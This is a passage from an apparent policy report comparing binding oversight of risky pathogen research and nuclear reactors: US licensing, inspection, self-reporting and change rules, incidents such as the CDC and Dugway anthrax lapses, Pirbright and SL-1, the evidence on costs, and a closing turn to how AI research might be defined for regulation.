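That last claim is hard to accept. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. Scientists now have to predict whether an experiment carries a "substantial risk", and two careful people may disagree. The suspended tuberculosis grants show that the wording could realistically be read too broadly.

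How much this matters depends partly on what the research achieves, and experts disagree about that too. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, seven said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced scientific knowledge, though one of the seven called the advances only incremental. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Supporters gave the example of quickly growing the Covid-19 virus in cells to test a vaccine, while one sceptic argued that scientists develop vaccines in response to threats found in nature. Eight people are too few to measure opinion in the field, but the split suggests that the board will struggle to weigh benefits consistently.

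Seven of the eight experts said that the research can be risky, and GAO found broad consensus on this in the literature. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from this research. Some raised the possibility that Covid-19 resulted from it, and one of the experts was convinced that it did, but the origin of Covid-19 remains disputed.

Some critics also doubt that the country needs another layer of review. Brenna Doran, an infection prevention consultant, asked what specific gap the new board would fill. In testimony to a Senate committee two years before the new policy, Wolinetz (2024) called the American system arguably the most rigorous in the world. Wolinetz accepted that each policy was a reaction to the threat people saw at the time, but said none had been put together in haste.

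The history since 2017 is a fairly good answer to Doran. Funding agencies decided which of their own projects needed outside review, and very few reached the panel. A board that can inspect projects without a referral addresses that problem directly, but it does much less to help scientists predict which experiments the government will fund.

### The missing board

The policy gave the funding agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the federal board. One section gives them 120 days, until 17 November, to issue detailed guidance, but another gives them 180 days, until 16 January 2027. Universities also have until 16 January to set up their review bodies.

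By early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that the board existed or that NIH had issued its final guidance. The agencies may have made progress without announcing it, but another delay wouldn't be surprising, since this government had already missed the 2025 deadline by more than ten months.

The delay matters because it keeps potentially dangerous projects suspended. NIH said at the end of its July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the suspension would continue until both the guidance and the review system were in place. Only then can the agencies process these projects under the new policy. Without a working board, a researcher whose tuberculosis grant NIH froze in July 2025 can't get a ruling on whether the experiment was dangerous.

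## How is nuclear work licensed and inspected?

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors, whether the owner is a power company, a university or a start-up. A privately funded virus experiment can fall outside the federal rules on gain-of-function research, but a privately funded reactor still needs a license. International safeguards are a separate system.

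### From state monopoly to private licences

Congress began by prohibiting private ownership of most plants that could make fissionable material (material that can sustain a chain reaction, such as plutonium or enriched uranium). The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* also transferred ownership of all such material to a new Atomic Energy Commission, which had to compensate anyone who already owned some. The NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1962* describes the result as "a virtual Government monopoly".

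Even this law left room for research. A private laboratory could own a production plant if the plant was useful for research and too small to make enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. The commission had to supply researchers with fissionable material, though never enough for a weapon, and had to take it back from anyone who ignored its safety standards.

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 even though it admitted in the opening section that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that the law would need revision.

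The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 revised the 1946 law to let companies own reactors, but only under licence. Under the United States Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015), an applicant for a commercial licence must have a useful purpose that justifies the amount of nuclear material, be equipped to meet the safety standards, and agree to give the regulator the technical information it needs. The regulator must refuse any licence it thinks would endanger national security or public health.

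The 1954 Act also gave the Atomic Energy Commission two jobs that were hard to combine, encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. According to the NRC's *Our History*, critics in the 1960s said the commission's rules on radiation, reactor safety and plant siting were too weak. Supporters and opponents eventually agreed that different agencies should do the two jobs. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, and the NRC took over regulation in January 1975. Research and promotion went to another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy.

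### From safety analysis to operating licence

On the traditional route, a company needs a construction permit to build a power reactor and an operating licence to run it. It can instead apply for a combined licence that covers both.

Whichever route it takes, the company must write a safety analysis report. The report describes the site, the design and possible accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe. For each accident, the company calculates how the equipment would respond and how much radioactive material could escape. The company submits a preliminary version with its application for a construction permit and a final version with its application for an operating licence. It has to keep the final version up to date, because that version becomes the baseline for judging later changes.

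NRC engineers check the analysis and ask for more evidence where they find it weak. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, gives its own opinion. People the plant could affect may also raise objections, and the agency holds a hearing on those it accepts for review. The 1954 Act provides for some hearings even when nobody objects, and the NRC has revisited that process several times in two decades (Federal Register, 2026).

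An operating licence lasts for up to 40 years, and the company can apply to renew it. The licence contains technical specifications, which include the minimum equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. If an emergency pump fails and the company can't repair it within the time allowed, the company usually has to shut the reactor down, even if the NRC hasn't issued an order. This avoids an argument about how serious the danger is while the fault remains.

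Reactor operators need their own licences. They must pass a written examination and an operating test, and they continue training afterwards. The NRC put much more emphasis on operator training after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where about half of a reactor's core melted.

### Inspectors with desks at the plant

Since the late 1970s, the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. NRC regulations give them the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the company to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Resident inspectors watch tests, visit the control room and read maintenance records. The agency moves them to other sites after some years, partly so that they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

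Specialists visit plants to examine subjects such as radiation protection. Three inspected the Palisades plant in Michigan in February and March 2026. NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (2026) lists two findings, both rated "Green", the lowest of four grades of safety significance. Both involved violations, but the agency issued no formal citation. The company had 30 days to dispute the findings.

The inspection report is dated 31 August, more than five months after the inspection ended. That delay may be acceptable for minor violations, but it would be far too long for a serious one. Resident inspectors help because they can raise an urgent problem with the company the same day.

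The NRC also relies on companies to report their own problems. In 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident, Congress made it a condition of commercial licences that companies immediately report any accident that could release more radioactive material than is allowed in normal operation. A company that fails to do so can lose its licence.

NRC regulations also require companies to report many less serious events, such as the failure of a safety system. The company must telephone the agency within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and usually send a written report within 60 days. These rules cover failures that hurt nobody, whereas SB 53's rule on loss of control over an AI model applies only when someone is hurt.

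If the NRC loses confidence in a plant, it can order an immediate shutdown. It did this in March 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. The reactors stayed shut for about two years. The NRC acted on the operators' behavior, without waiting for an accident or a major equipment failure.

### Changes that an operator may make alone

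A plant makes far too many small changes over its lifetime for the NRC to approve each one. Section 50.59 of the nuclear regulations, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, therefore lets a licence holder make some of them without asking. The company can modify the plant, rewrite a procedure or run an experiment if this doesn't require new technical specifications and doesn't meet any of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment before making a change that would do any of the following:

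- cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either (four criteria)
- create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result from those already analysed (two criteria)
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that contain radioactive material
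- depart from the calculation methods behind the safety analysis, unless the new results are at least as cautious or essentially the same, or the NRC has approved the new method for that use

A company might want to replace the mechanical controls on several emergency cooling valves with software. The valves would open slightly more slowly but still within the time the safety analysis assumed, so the speed probably wouldn't be a problem. However, one software error could jam all the valves at once. If the existing analysis only considered valves failing one at a time, the change could produce a malfunction with a different result from those already analyzed, and the company would have to ask the NRC first.

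If the company decides it doesn't need permission, it must write down why. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of procedures and experiments for five years. At least every two years, it sends the NRC a summary of what it changed. Inspectors can then look for changes the company should have submitted.

The rule saves the regulator's time for changes that might matter, but the company judges its own changes, and people can disagree about what "minimal" means. The rule also depends on a detailed safety analysis that the NRC has already reviewed. Without one, nobody could tell whether a change made an accident more likely.

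In July 2026, the NRC proposed to give companies more freedom under section 50.59. They could use numerical risk estimates, such as how often the core is likely to suffer damage, to show that an increase in risk is minimal. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that companies could also change some calculation methods without approval if the NRC had approved their process for validating them. The agency argues that the current rule can require an amendment simply because a company has replaced an older tool with a better one. This is a fair complaint, but the change would make the NRC more dependent on the quality of the companies' models.

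### A lighter licence for research

Research reactors mostly produce neutrons for experiments and train students. They are usually much smaller than power reactors, so an accident could do less damage. Section 104(c) of the 1954 Act requires the NRC to impose only the minimum regulation that protects public health and national security. The regulation must also allow "widespread and diverse research and development", according to PolicyRisk's copy of the current text, *Medical, Industrial, and Commercial Licenses*.

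This is much narrower than the research exemption in the EU AI Act. A university still needs a licence for its reactor, so it must write a safety analysis, accept technical specifications, and have plans for security and emergencies. A committee reviews the experiments, and licensed operators run the reactor, though students may handle the controls under their supervision. The NRC sends inspectors to visit but doesn't station any there.

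Section 50.59 also applies, because it covers every holder of an operating licence. A physicist can run an experiment without the NRC's approval if the reactor's safety analysis already covers it, which reduces the burden on research, but an experiment that could cause a new type of accident needs approval.

Research reactors also face limits on commercial use. Under a 2024 amendment, no more than 75% of the annual cost of owning and running the reactor may go towards selling energy or other services, and no more than 50% towards selling energy. Sales for research or education don't count towards the 75%. The limits are generous, since an operator can spend most of a reactor's budget on commercial work and still qualify for the lighter rules. But they stop a company from getting those rules for an ordinary power station by calling it research.

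The Department of Energy mostly oversees its own nuclear laboratories and reactors without the NRC. It sorts its facilities into three hazard categories by how far the effects of an accident could reach. An accident at a Category 1 facility could have significant effects outside the site. At a Category 2 facility, they could spread beyond the immediate area but not beyond the site, and at a Category 3 facility they would be local. Facilities with too little radioactive material for Category 3 face lighter requirements.

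Officials generally base a facility's hazard category on what could happen if nobody contained the release, so a laboratory can't choose a lower category just because it has good filters. The contractor running the facility must then write a safety analysis and get the department's approval. Greater hazards require a more detailed analysis. The system matches the amount of analysis to the danger quite well, but the department that wants the research done also judges whether it is safe.

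### Knowledge that starts out secret

Nuclear law controls information as well as reactors and material. Restricted Data is a legal category that covers all information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of fissionable material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has removed the information from the category.

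Restricted Data is often called "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody creates it, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. On a literal reading, a private physicist who worked out a weapon design at home, with no government money or documents, could break the law by sharing it.

The rule was added late to the 1946 Act. Senator Brien McMahon's original bill was fairly liberal about scientific research. According to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, more conservative members of Congress then toughened it, changing a section called "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

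The government tested this power in 1979 against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. The magazine planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to secret documents and wrote the article from public sources and interviews. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication.

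In September, while the case was on appeal, a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. Higher courts therefore never decided whether the government can constitutionally treat privately produced knowledge as secret from birth. The case showed how hard it is to keep a design secret once outsiders can work it out from public material. Uranium and plutonium are easier to control than designs because they are scarce and expensive to make.

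### Insurance before an accident

A serious reactor accident could cost more than the company responsible could pay. In the 1950s, insurers wouldn't offer enough coverage, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without it. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires reactor operators to arrange in advance for money to compensate victims and limits how much the industry can owe.

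The operator of each power reactor must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, the operators of all the country's large power reactors have to contribute to a shared fund, up to a maximum for each reactor. Congress can decide how to pay for any damage beyond that.

The shared fund gives every operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, and victims' compensation doesn't depend on one company staying solvent. But the liability limit is a kind of subsidy, because the public bears the risk of the worst accidents. The limit may also slightly weaken a company's incentive to prevent them, which makes licensing and inspection more important.

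### The case for a faster regulator

By 2025, politicians from both parties thought the NRC was too slow. Congress had passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, telling the agency to work efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

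According to the order, the government authorised 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies went on to complete, but only two of those authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. The order blames an agency that charges applicants by the hour and tries to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" while ignoring the downsides of having less nuclear power, including pollution from other energy sources. It also mentions the electricity that AI needs.

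American utilities largely stopped ordering reactors after 1978, leaving the NRC much less to approve, so the numbers don't show that the agency caused the decline. There is better evidence that the licensing process itself caused delays. Hearings on contested applications often took years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The NRC has also acknowledged that some design changes it had to approve during construction of the Vogtle plant in Georgia may not have been important to safety.

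Executive Order 14300 gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an existing one can continue operating. Caps on the agency's fees enforce these deadlines. The order also directs the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations by 23 November 2026 and to cut staff, though teams that license new reactors can grow.

The first major change to the reactor rules, made in October 2026, lets companies support a commercial application with data from test reactors run by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. A week later, the NRC finalised a new schedule for contested hearings, under which most cases should finish in about a year and the simplest in six months. Hearings will start soon after the agency accepts an objection, without waiting for its engineers to complete their work.

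The largest package wasn't ready by the deadline. The NRC had proposed it in July, in a document of more than 550 pages that includes the changes to section 50.59. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the package could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. It would also double the length of a licence renewal to 40 years. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had expected the commissioners to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

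### Worries about independence

Regulators can speed up decisions without making them worse. For example, holding a hearing while engineers are still reviewing an application saves time without removing either check, and the NRC says applicants must meet the same standards as before. The more serious worries are about changes to who does the checking.

The order states that the agency's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety". This is fairly close to the combination of duties that Congress ended in 1974, although the NRC still doesn't build or fund reactors as the Atomic Energy Commission did. But an official who has to promote a technology and meet a deadline may find it harder to refuse a licence.

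Using test data raises a similar problem. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to look only at risks from new commercial use when the Department of Energy had already tested a design. That would have let a department that promotes nuclear power settle much of the safety case. The final rule is more cautious. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants must still show that they meet NRC requirements and identify any differences between the test reactor and the commercial one.

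The president has also put pressure on the commissioners. The 1946 Act allowed a president to remove an atomic energy commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Congress later gave NRC commissioners the same protection. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. The remaining commissioners therefore have a reason to hesitate before making a decision the president would dislike.

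In November 2026, the NRC narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to new designs and to issues important for safety. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported the change in the agency's announcement (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). It makes sense not to spend experts' time on routine questions, but the accident at Three Mile Island grew out of small equipment failures, so concentrating on what is new could miss a familiar problem that turns out to be dangerous.

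Radiation limits are also disputed. The NRC has long told companies to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" because it assumes that any dose carries some risk. Executive Order 14300 claims that this assumption lacks a sound scientific basis, and the agency has proposed replacing the principle with fixed numerical thresholds. The NRC's own history, however, describes the danger of low doses as an open and often controversial question. Officials told reporters that the existing dose limits would remain, but the proposal would let companies request higher limits for the public in certain circumstances.

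In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to ask whether the NRC had studied the combined effect of all these changes. The senators supported efficient regulation but counted 27 rulemakings affecting 47 regulations, as well as a reorganisation and new inspection procedures. They gave the NRC 15 days to justify each important change and hand over the formal objections its employees had filed. Ten days after the letter, GAO's *Nuclear Power* recommended that the NRC improve how it assesses its staffing needs, since it expects many more applications for advanced reactors.

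## Do binding regimes prevent accidents, and what do they cost?

Binding rules on dangerous research probably prevent some accidents, but nobody knows how many. Serious accidents are so rare that a careless laboratory can go decades without one, and laboratories don't notice or report every incident. The American pathogen rules also applied at the same time to every laboratory with a listed agent, so there was no unregulated group for comparison.

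Comparing accidents before and after regulation is hardly possible either. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the FBI asked CDC which laboratories held the bacterium. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, explains that CDC's list was probably incomplete, because only laboratories that had sent or received anthrax since April 1997 had to register. Without knowing which laboratories held anthrax, the government couldn't count the accidents involving it.

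The remaining evidence is incident reports, audits and investigations of particular failures. These show much more clearly how the rules fail than what they prevent.

### A thousand reports and two illnesses

The table gives official totals for the releases of select agents that laboratories reported in five recent years.

| Year | Reports of releases | Workers who fell ill |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 193 | 0 |
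| 2020 | 158 | 1 |
| 2022 | 170 | 0 |
| 2023 | 215 | 1 |
| 2024 | 273 | 0 |

The 2018 figures are from an official report quoted in Judicial Watch's *Records reveal safety lapses, violations at US labs*, and the 2020 figures are from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report to Congress* (2021). The rest are from the program's annual summaries. Across all years, the figures total 1,009 reports and two illnesses. The program found that the worker who fell ill in 2023 didn't infect anyone else.

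This is a good record, but it isn't an accident rate, because nobody counts the laboratories' experiments. Unregistered laboratories also sent in many of the reports, including 127 of the 193 in 2018. The number of reports rose by 60% between 2022 and 2024. More inspections can't explain the increase, since the Federal Select Agent Program made 197 in 2022 and 196 in 2024. We can't tell from the totals whether laboratories had more accidents or became more willing to report them.

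Some incidents were missing from the totals or could not be identified in them. In its 2016 audit, *High-Containment Laboratories*, GAO looked for cases in which scientists wrongly believed they had killed a pathogen. The program knew of 10 cases between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found another 11. The reporting form had no place to record this kind of failure until November 2017.

The record on theft looks even better. Laboratories had reported no thefts since reporting began in 2003, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). Morse describes a review of 88 reported losses from 2004 to 2010 that confirmed only one, a fungus lost in the post. The FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. But experts told GAO that a thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more elsewhere, and the inspectors' vial counts wouldn't reveal it. The absence of reported thefts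 might mean that security works, that few people have tried to steal anything, or that thefts went unnoticed.

### Live anthrax from licensed laboratories

In June 2014, a scientist at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta was testing a faster way to identify anthrax. Working at biosafety level 3, the scientist treated the bacteria with chemicals meant to kill them, then put samples on plates to see whether anything grew. A colleague from another laboratory had recommended waiting 48 hours. The scientist checked after 24 hours, saw no growth, and moved the material to level 2 laboratories, which have weaker precautions.

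CDC discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had planned to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door, so the plates went back into the incubator. A week later, a second scientist saw anthrax growing on one of them. CDC (2014) acknowledged that it would never have discovered the mistake if the scientist had sterilised the plates as planned.

About 75 employees may have been exposed to anthrax, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*. CDC later concluded that the danger had been very small. When its scientists put 50,000 spores through the same 24-hour treatment as the transferred material, only four colonies grew.

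CDC mainly blamed the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff. It also knew of four similar incidents at the agency in the previous ten years. After one of these, in 2006, the same laboratory had introduced extra checks on anthrax DNA leaving the building. The laboratory didn't apply those checks in the 2014 experiment, which used proteins instead of DNA.

A larger failure came to light in May 2015, when a private company found live anthrax in a sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that was supposed to kill the spores with radiation before shipping them. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018) reports 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors over about 12 years. No one is known to have fallen ill.

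Inspectors had visited Dugway throughout this period. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that inspectors read the written procedures and looked at the building but didn't review how the laboratory produced its samples. Inspections took place only every two to three years. Laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to do less work with select agents while the inspectors were there.

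Investigators disagreed about how much the staff were to blame. According to Inside Defense, a Pentagon review in July 2015 concluded that the staff seemed to have followed their protocols correctly but that the protocols were deficient. Five months later, the Army described a "culture of complacency" dating back to at least 2008. Some employees had manipulated or carelessly prepared the certificates stating that the spores were dead.

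Even so, the Army held no individual or institution directly responsible, because scientists don't fully understand how spores survive radiation. That conclusion deserves some scepticism, since the Army was investigating itself. But the Army had a fair complaint about the law. A laboratory must register if it has even one live spore, and the only way to prove a batch has none is to test all of it, which uses it up.

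The power to stop work did prove useful at Dugway. When the Army's investigators found contamination outside the containment equipment, CDC inspected again and suspended the laboratory's registration within days. In 2017, the program began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing pathogens and stopped announcing its routine verification inspections in advance. The Defense Department had carried out 18 of the Army's 35 recommendations by March 2018, but GAO found that the department had no way to measure whether they worked.

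### The leak at Pirbright

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease broke out near Pirbright in southern England. The virus had probably leaked from broken pipework at a site shared by a government-funded research institute and a vaccine company. It infected livestock on eight farms. The Organic Research Centre's *Pirbright FMD report* (2020) cites an estimated cost to British farmers of £100 million, though the centre is a campaigning organisation and doesn't explain the figure.

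Britain's Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed and inspected the site and was also a major customer for the research. Defra (2008) reported that a government review led by Bill Callaghan had concluded that the department should not do all of these jobs.

Iain Anderson, who led another official review, called the outbreak "an avoidable event that should never have happened", according to Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak*. He criticised poor management and underfunding at a "shabby and dilapidated" laboratory. The House of Commons Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills Committee's *Sixth Report* quotes his view that Defra's regulation was too weak for the site's risks, although its regulator was "doing his best with limited resources".

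So Defra's conflict of interest may not have caused the leak. An independent inspector with no money or staff might have missed the pipes too. But a department that pays for research has a reason to avoid ordering expensive repairs, because it may end up paying for them.

In April 2008, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's independent workplace safety regulator, took over inspection and enforcement at laboratories handling animal pathogens, while Defra continued to issue licences. Some research at Pirbright had continued, but the UK Government said work with live animal viruses could not resume elsewhere on the site until HSE had inspected it.

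Callaghan (2007) believed that good regulation could bring the risk of another such escape "very close to zero". This was an expert's judgment, and a few years without an escape wouldn't confirm it. HSE had overseen British laboratories with human pathogens since 1978, whereas the 2007 escape came from the part of the system where the laboratories' customer still inspected them. This rough comparison is suggestive, but it rests on only one accident.

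### Three deaths at a government reactor

On 3 January 1961, a fatal accident occurred at SL-1, a small Army prototype reactor in Idaho designed to supply power and heat to remote bases. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactor, so it didn't need the licence required for a private reactor.

After a holiday shutdown, three operators were reconnecting the control rods, which absorb neutrons to limit the chain reaction. One of them had to lift the central rod a few inches by hand. He raised it much too far, and the power surged in a fraction of a second. The water around the fuel flashed into steam and slammed into the top of the reactor vessel, killing all three men.

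Nobody knows why he lifted the rod so far. Operators had recorded many cases of rods sticking, so he may have pulled hard on one that suddenly came free. But the design was more to blame than the operator, because moving a single rod should never have caused an explosion. Designers of later reactors adopted the rule that a reactor must stay shut down even with its most powerful control rod fully withdrawn.

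This is one of the clearer examples of an accident leading to a useful rule. Engineers can check a design against the rule before anyone builds the reactor, and the rule doesn't depend on operators being careful. However, the case provides little evidence about whether licensing would have prevented the accident. An independent reviewer might have noticed the flaw, but engineers then had much less experience of how reactors fail than they do now.

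### Overseers with their own laboratories

The Select Agent Program has a milder version of Defra's conflict. CDC and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) each run half of the program, and both also run laboratories that it regulates. They agreed that CDC would lead inspections of laboratories owned by the Department of Agriculture, APHIS's parent, and that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's. GAO found that APHIS had led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories in 2015. APHIS officials said they had overlooked the agreement.

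GAO also found signs of uneven enforcement. Only one of the ten registrations that the program suspended or revoked from 2003 to 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory (presumably Dugway). But federal laboratories made up just 13% of registrations in 2024, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. If their share was similar in the earlier period, impartial enforcement would have produced about the same result.

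The program's treatment of federal laboratories is better evidence of leniency. The program referred various laboratories for investigation after they failed to kill a pathogen, but it did not refer the Department of Health and Human Services, CDC's parent, after two such incidents in 2014. No federal laboratory had ever been fined. The department's inspector general argued that a fine would only move money around within the government and that corrective plans work better. That may be true, but it means federal laboratories don't face one of the penalties that apply to everyone else.

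The National Institutes of Health had a similar conflict of interest when it chose which of its own gain-of-function projects to send to outside review. The Atomic Energy Commission also had one when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The same complaint has come up in several fields, although none of these cases proves that the conflict caused an accident.

Separating regulators from the laboratories they oversee also has drawbacks. Program officials told GAO that being part of CDC gives inspectors quick access to scientists and helped them respond to the Dugway shipments. Canada's pathogen regulator also belongs to the same department as some of the laboratories it oversees. GAO compared how countries organise their oversight but not their accident rates.

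An independent inspector can still look at the wrong things. Experts complained to GAO that American inspectors spent too much time counting vials and too little on whether laboratory procedures were safe. Inspectors also checked that nicknames such as "Rob" matched registered names such as "Robert". APHIS officials admitted that it is much easier to check a lock than to judge whether somebody works safely. Regulators in Britain and Canada put less effort into inventories because they had not found that strict counting reduced accidents.

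Oversight also depends on staffing. APHIS had only seven inspectors in 2015, and they generally spent 50% to 75% of their time travelling. The agency later asked a security specialist to inspect ventilation systems, which keep pathogens from escaping, though this was outside his field.

### Fewer papers for the money

The best-known study of what the pathogen laws cost research is from 2010. Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002 and compared them with research funding. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules don't cover. Morse reports these results:

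| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* quotes the researchers' estimate that select agent research became two to five times as expensive. But the cost of a *Klebsiella* paper also rose by about half, which the pathogen laws can't explain. If anthrax and Ebola costs would otherwise have risen at the same rate as *Klebsiella* costs, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola.

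Even these smaller figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Morse objects that the study didn't consider changes in the kind of research being done. Animal experiments at high biosafety levels are expensive, and universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Funding also grew rapidly after the 2001 attacks, and a field that suddenly gets a lot of money may spend it on new buildings and equipment before it produces many papers. Morse worked for the CDC and helped design the original rules, so he isn't neutral, but these are reasonable objections.

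The laws didn't stop the research. The total number of papers rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists entered the field, though many didn't stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Scientists told Dias and her colleagues that their partnerships had survived, but that sending samples, particularly abroad, had become much slower.

Survey results are similar. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% had spent research money on security. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents. But surveys of people still in the field miss those who left because of the rules, and Morse mentions more than one prominent scientist who publicly gave up the work. Some laboratories reportedly destroyed their microbe collections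 instead of registering, but nobody seems to know how many.

Binding oversight also causes delays. One laboratory told GAO that it had lost a grant because the program took over a year to approve a change to its registration. In 2016, CDC took as long as 224 working days to issue an inspection report, and 27% of reports missed the 30-day target. By 2025, 88% were on time and the average was 19 working days, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Some of the delay was evidently avoidable and had little to do with how strict the rules were.

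### Why reactors became expensive

American reactors became much more expensive to build during the 1970s and 1980s, while safety rules became stricter. It is difficult to tell how much of the increase the rules caused, because companies were also building larger and more complicated plants, and high interest rates made every delay more expensive.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, broke construction costs down by component. "Soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Safety regulation explained only part of this rise, and falling productivity on building sites was also important.

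The weakness of this approach is that regulation can also raise soft costs. If a new rule makes workers redo a weld or wait for an inspector, the expense may look like poor productivity. The study is good evidence that regulation wasn't the only cause, but it can't show precisely how much regulation added to costs.

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some, including South Korea. This suggests that a country can regulate reactors without costs rising as they did in the United States, though the study didn't measure how strict each country's rules were.

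In a strongly critical reply, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2017) accused Lovering and her colleagues of selecting data and of including early demonstration reactors that make the trends misleading. They also objected to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest during construction. That omission matters here because delaying a reactor is one of the main ways a regulator can make it more expensive.

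### Stronger and weaker evidence

The evidence is strongest for requiring laboratories to register and report. In 1995, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post using a false letterhead. No law barred him from having the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with wire fraud. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, Canadian officials couldn't tell which laboratories held samples of the virus because nobody had to report it. Registration addresses both problems, but only if laboratories know what they have. In 2014, staff found decades-old vials of smallpox in a government storage room near Washington.

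Direct evidence also shows that suspending a licence stops dangerous work, as it did at Dugway. It is much less clear that the threat of suspension makes other laboratories more careful. Many researchers worry that breaking a rule by accident could damage their careers. This worry might make them more careful, but it might also discourage them from reporting mistakes.

Background checks could plausibly prevent misuse, but there is little direct evidence that they do. Researchers in one survey considered them the most effective part of the American rules, but nobody knows whether any of the people refused access would have misused a pathogen. Investigators believe the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a federal laboratory, and the sender may have been the kind of insider whom a records check would miss.

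The clearest recurring failure is ignoring earlier warnings. CDC had four similar incidents before 2014, Dugway's managers played down past mishaps, and SL-1's operators repeatedly recorded control rods sticking. Routine inspections caught neither of the anthrax failures. One came to light through a customer's test, and the other because a steriliser door was hard to open.

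## What would count as dangerous AI research?

Lawmakers can't license or inspect dangerous AI research until they have chosen a trigger, the criterion that determines which work the rules cover. The main candidates are a model's training compute, the abilities it shows in tests, the research's likely result, and the company's size or spending. Each has a parallel in older law, and several bills combine them.

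The basic difficulty is that a company knows its budget and planned compute before training begins but can't test whether a model could help somebody make a weapon until the model exists.

### Counting operations

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 use training compute as the trigger, which works rather like a limit on the quantity of nuclear material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set such a limit for private research plants.

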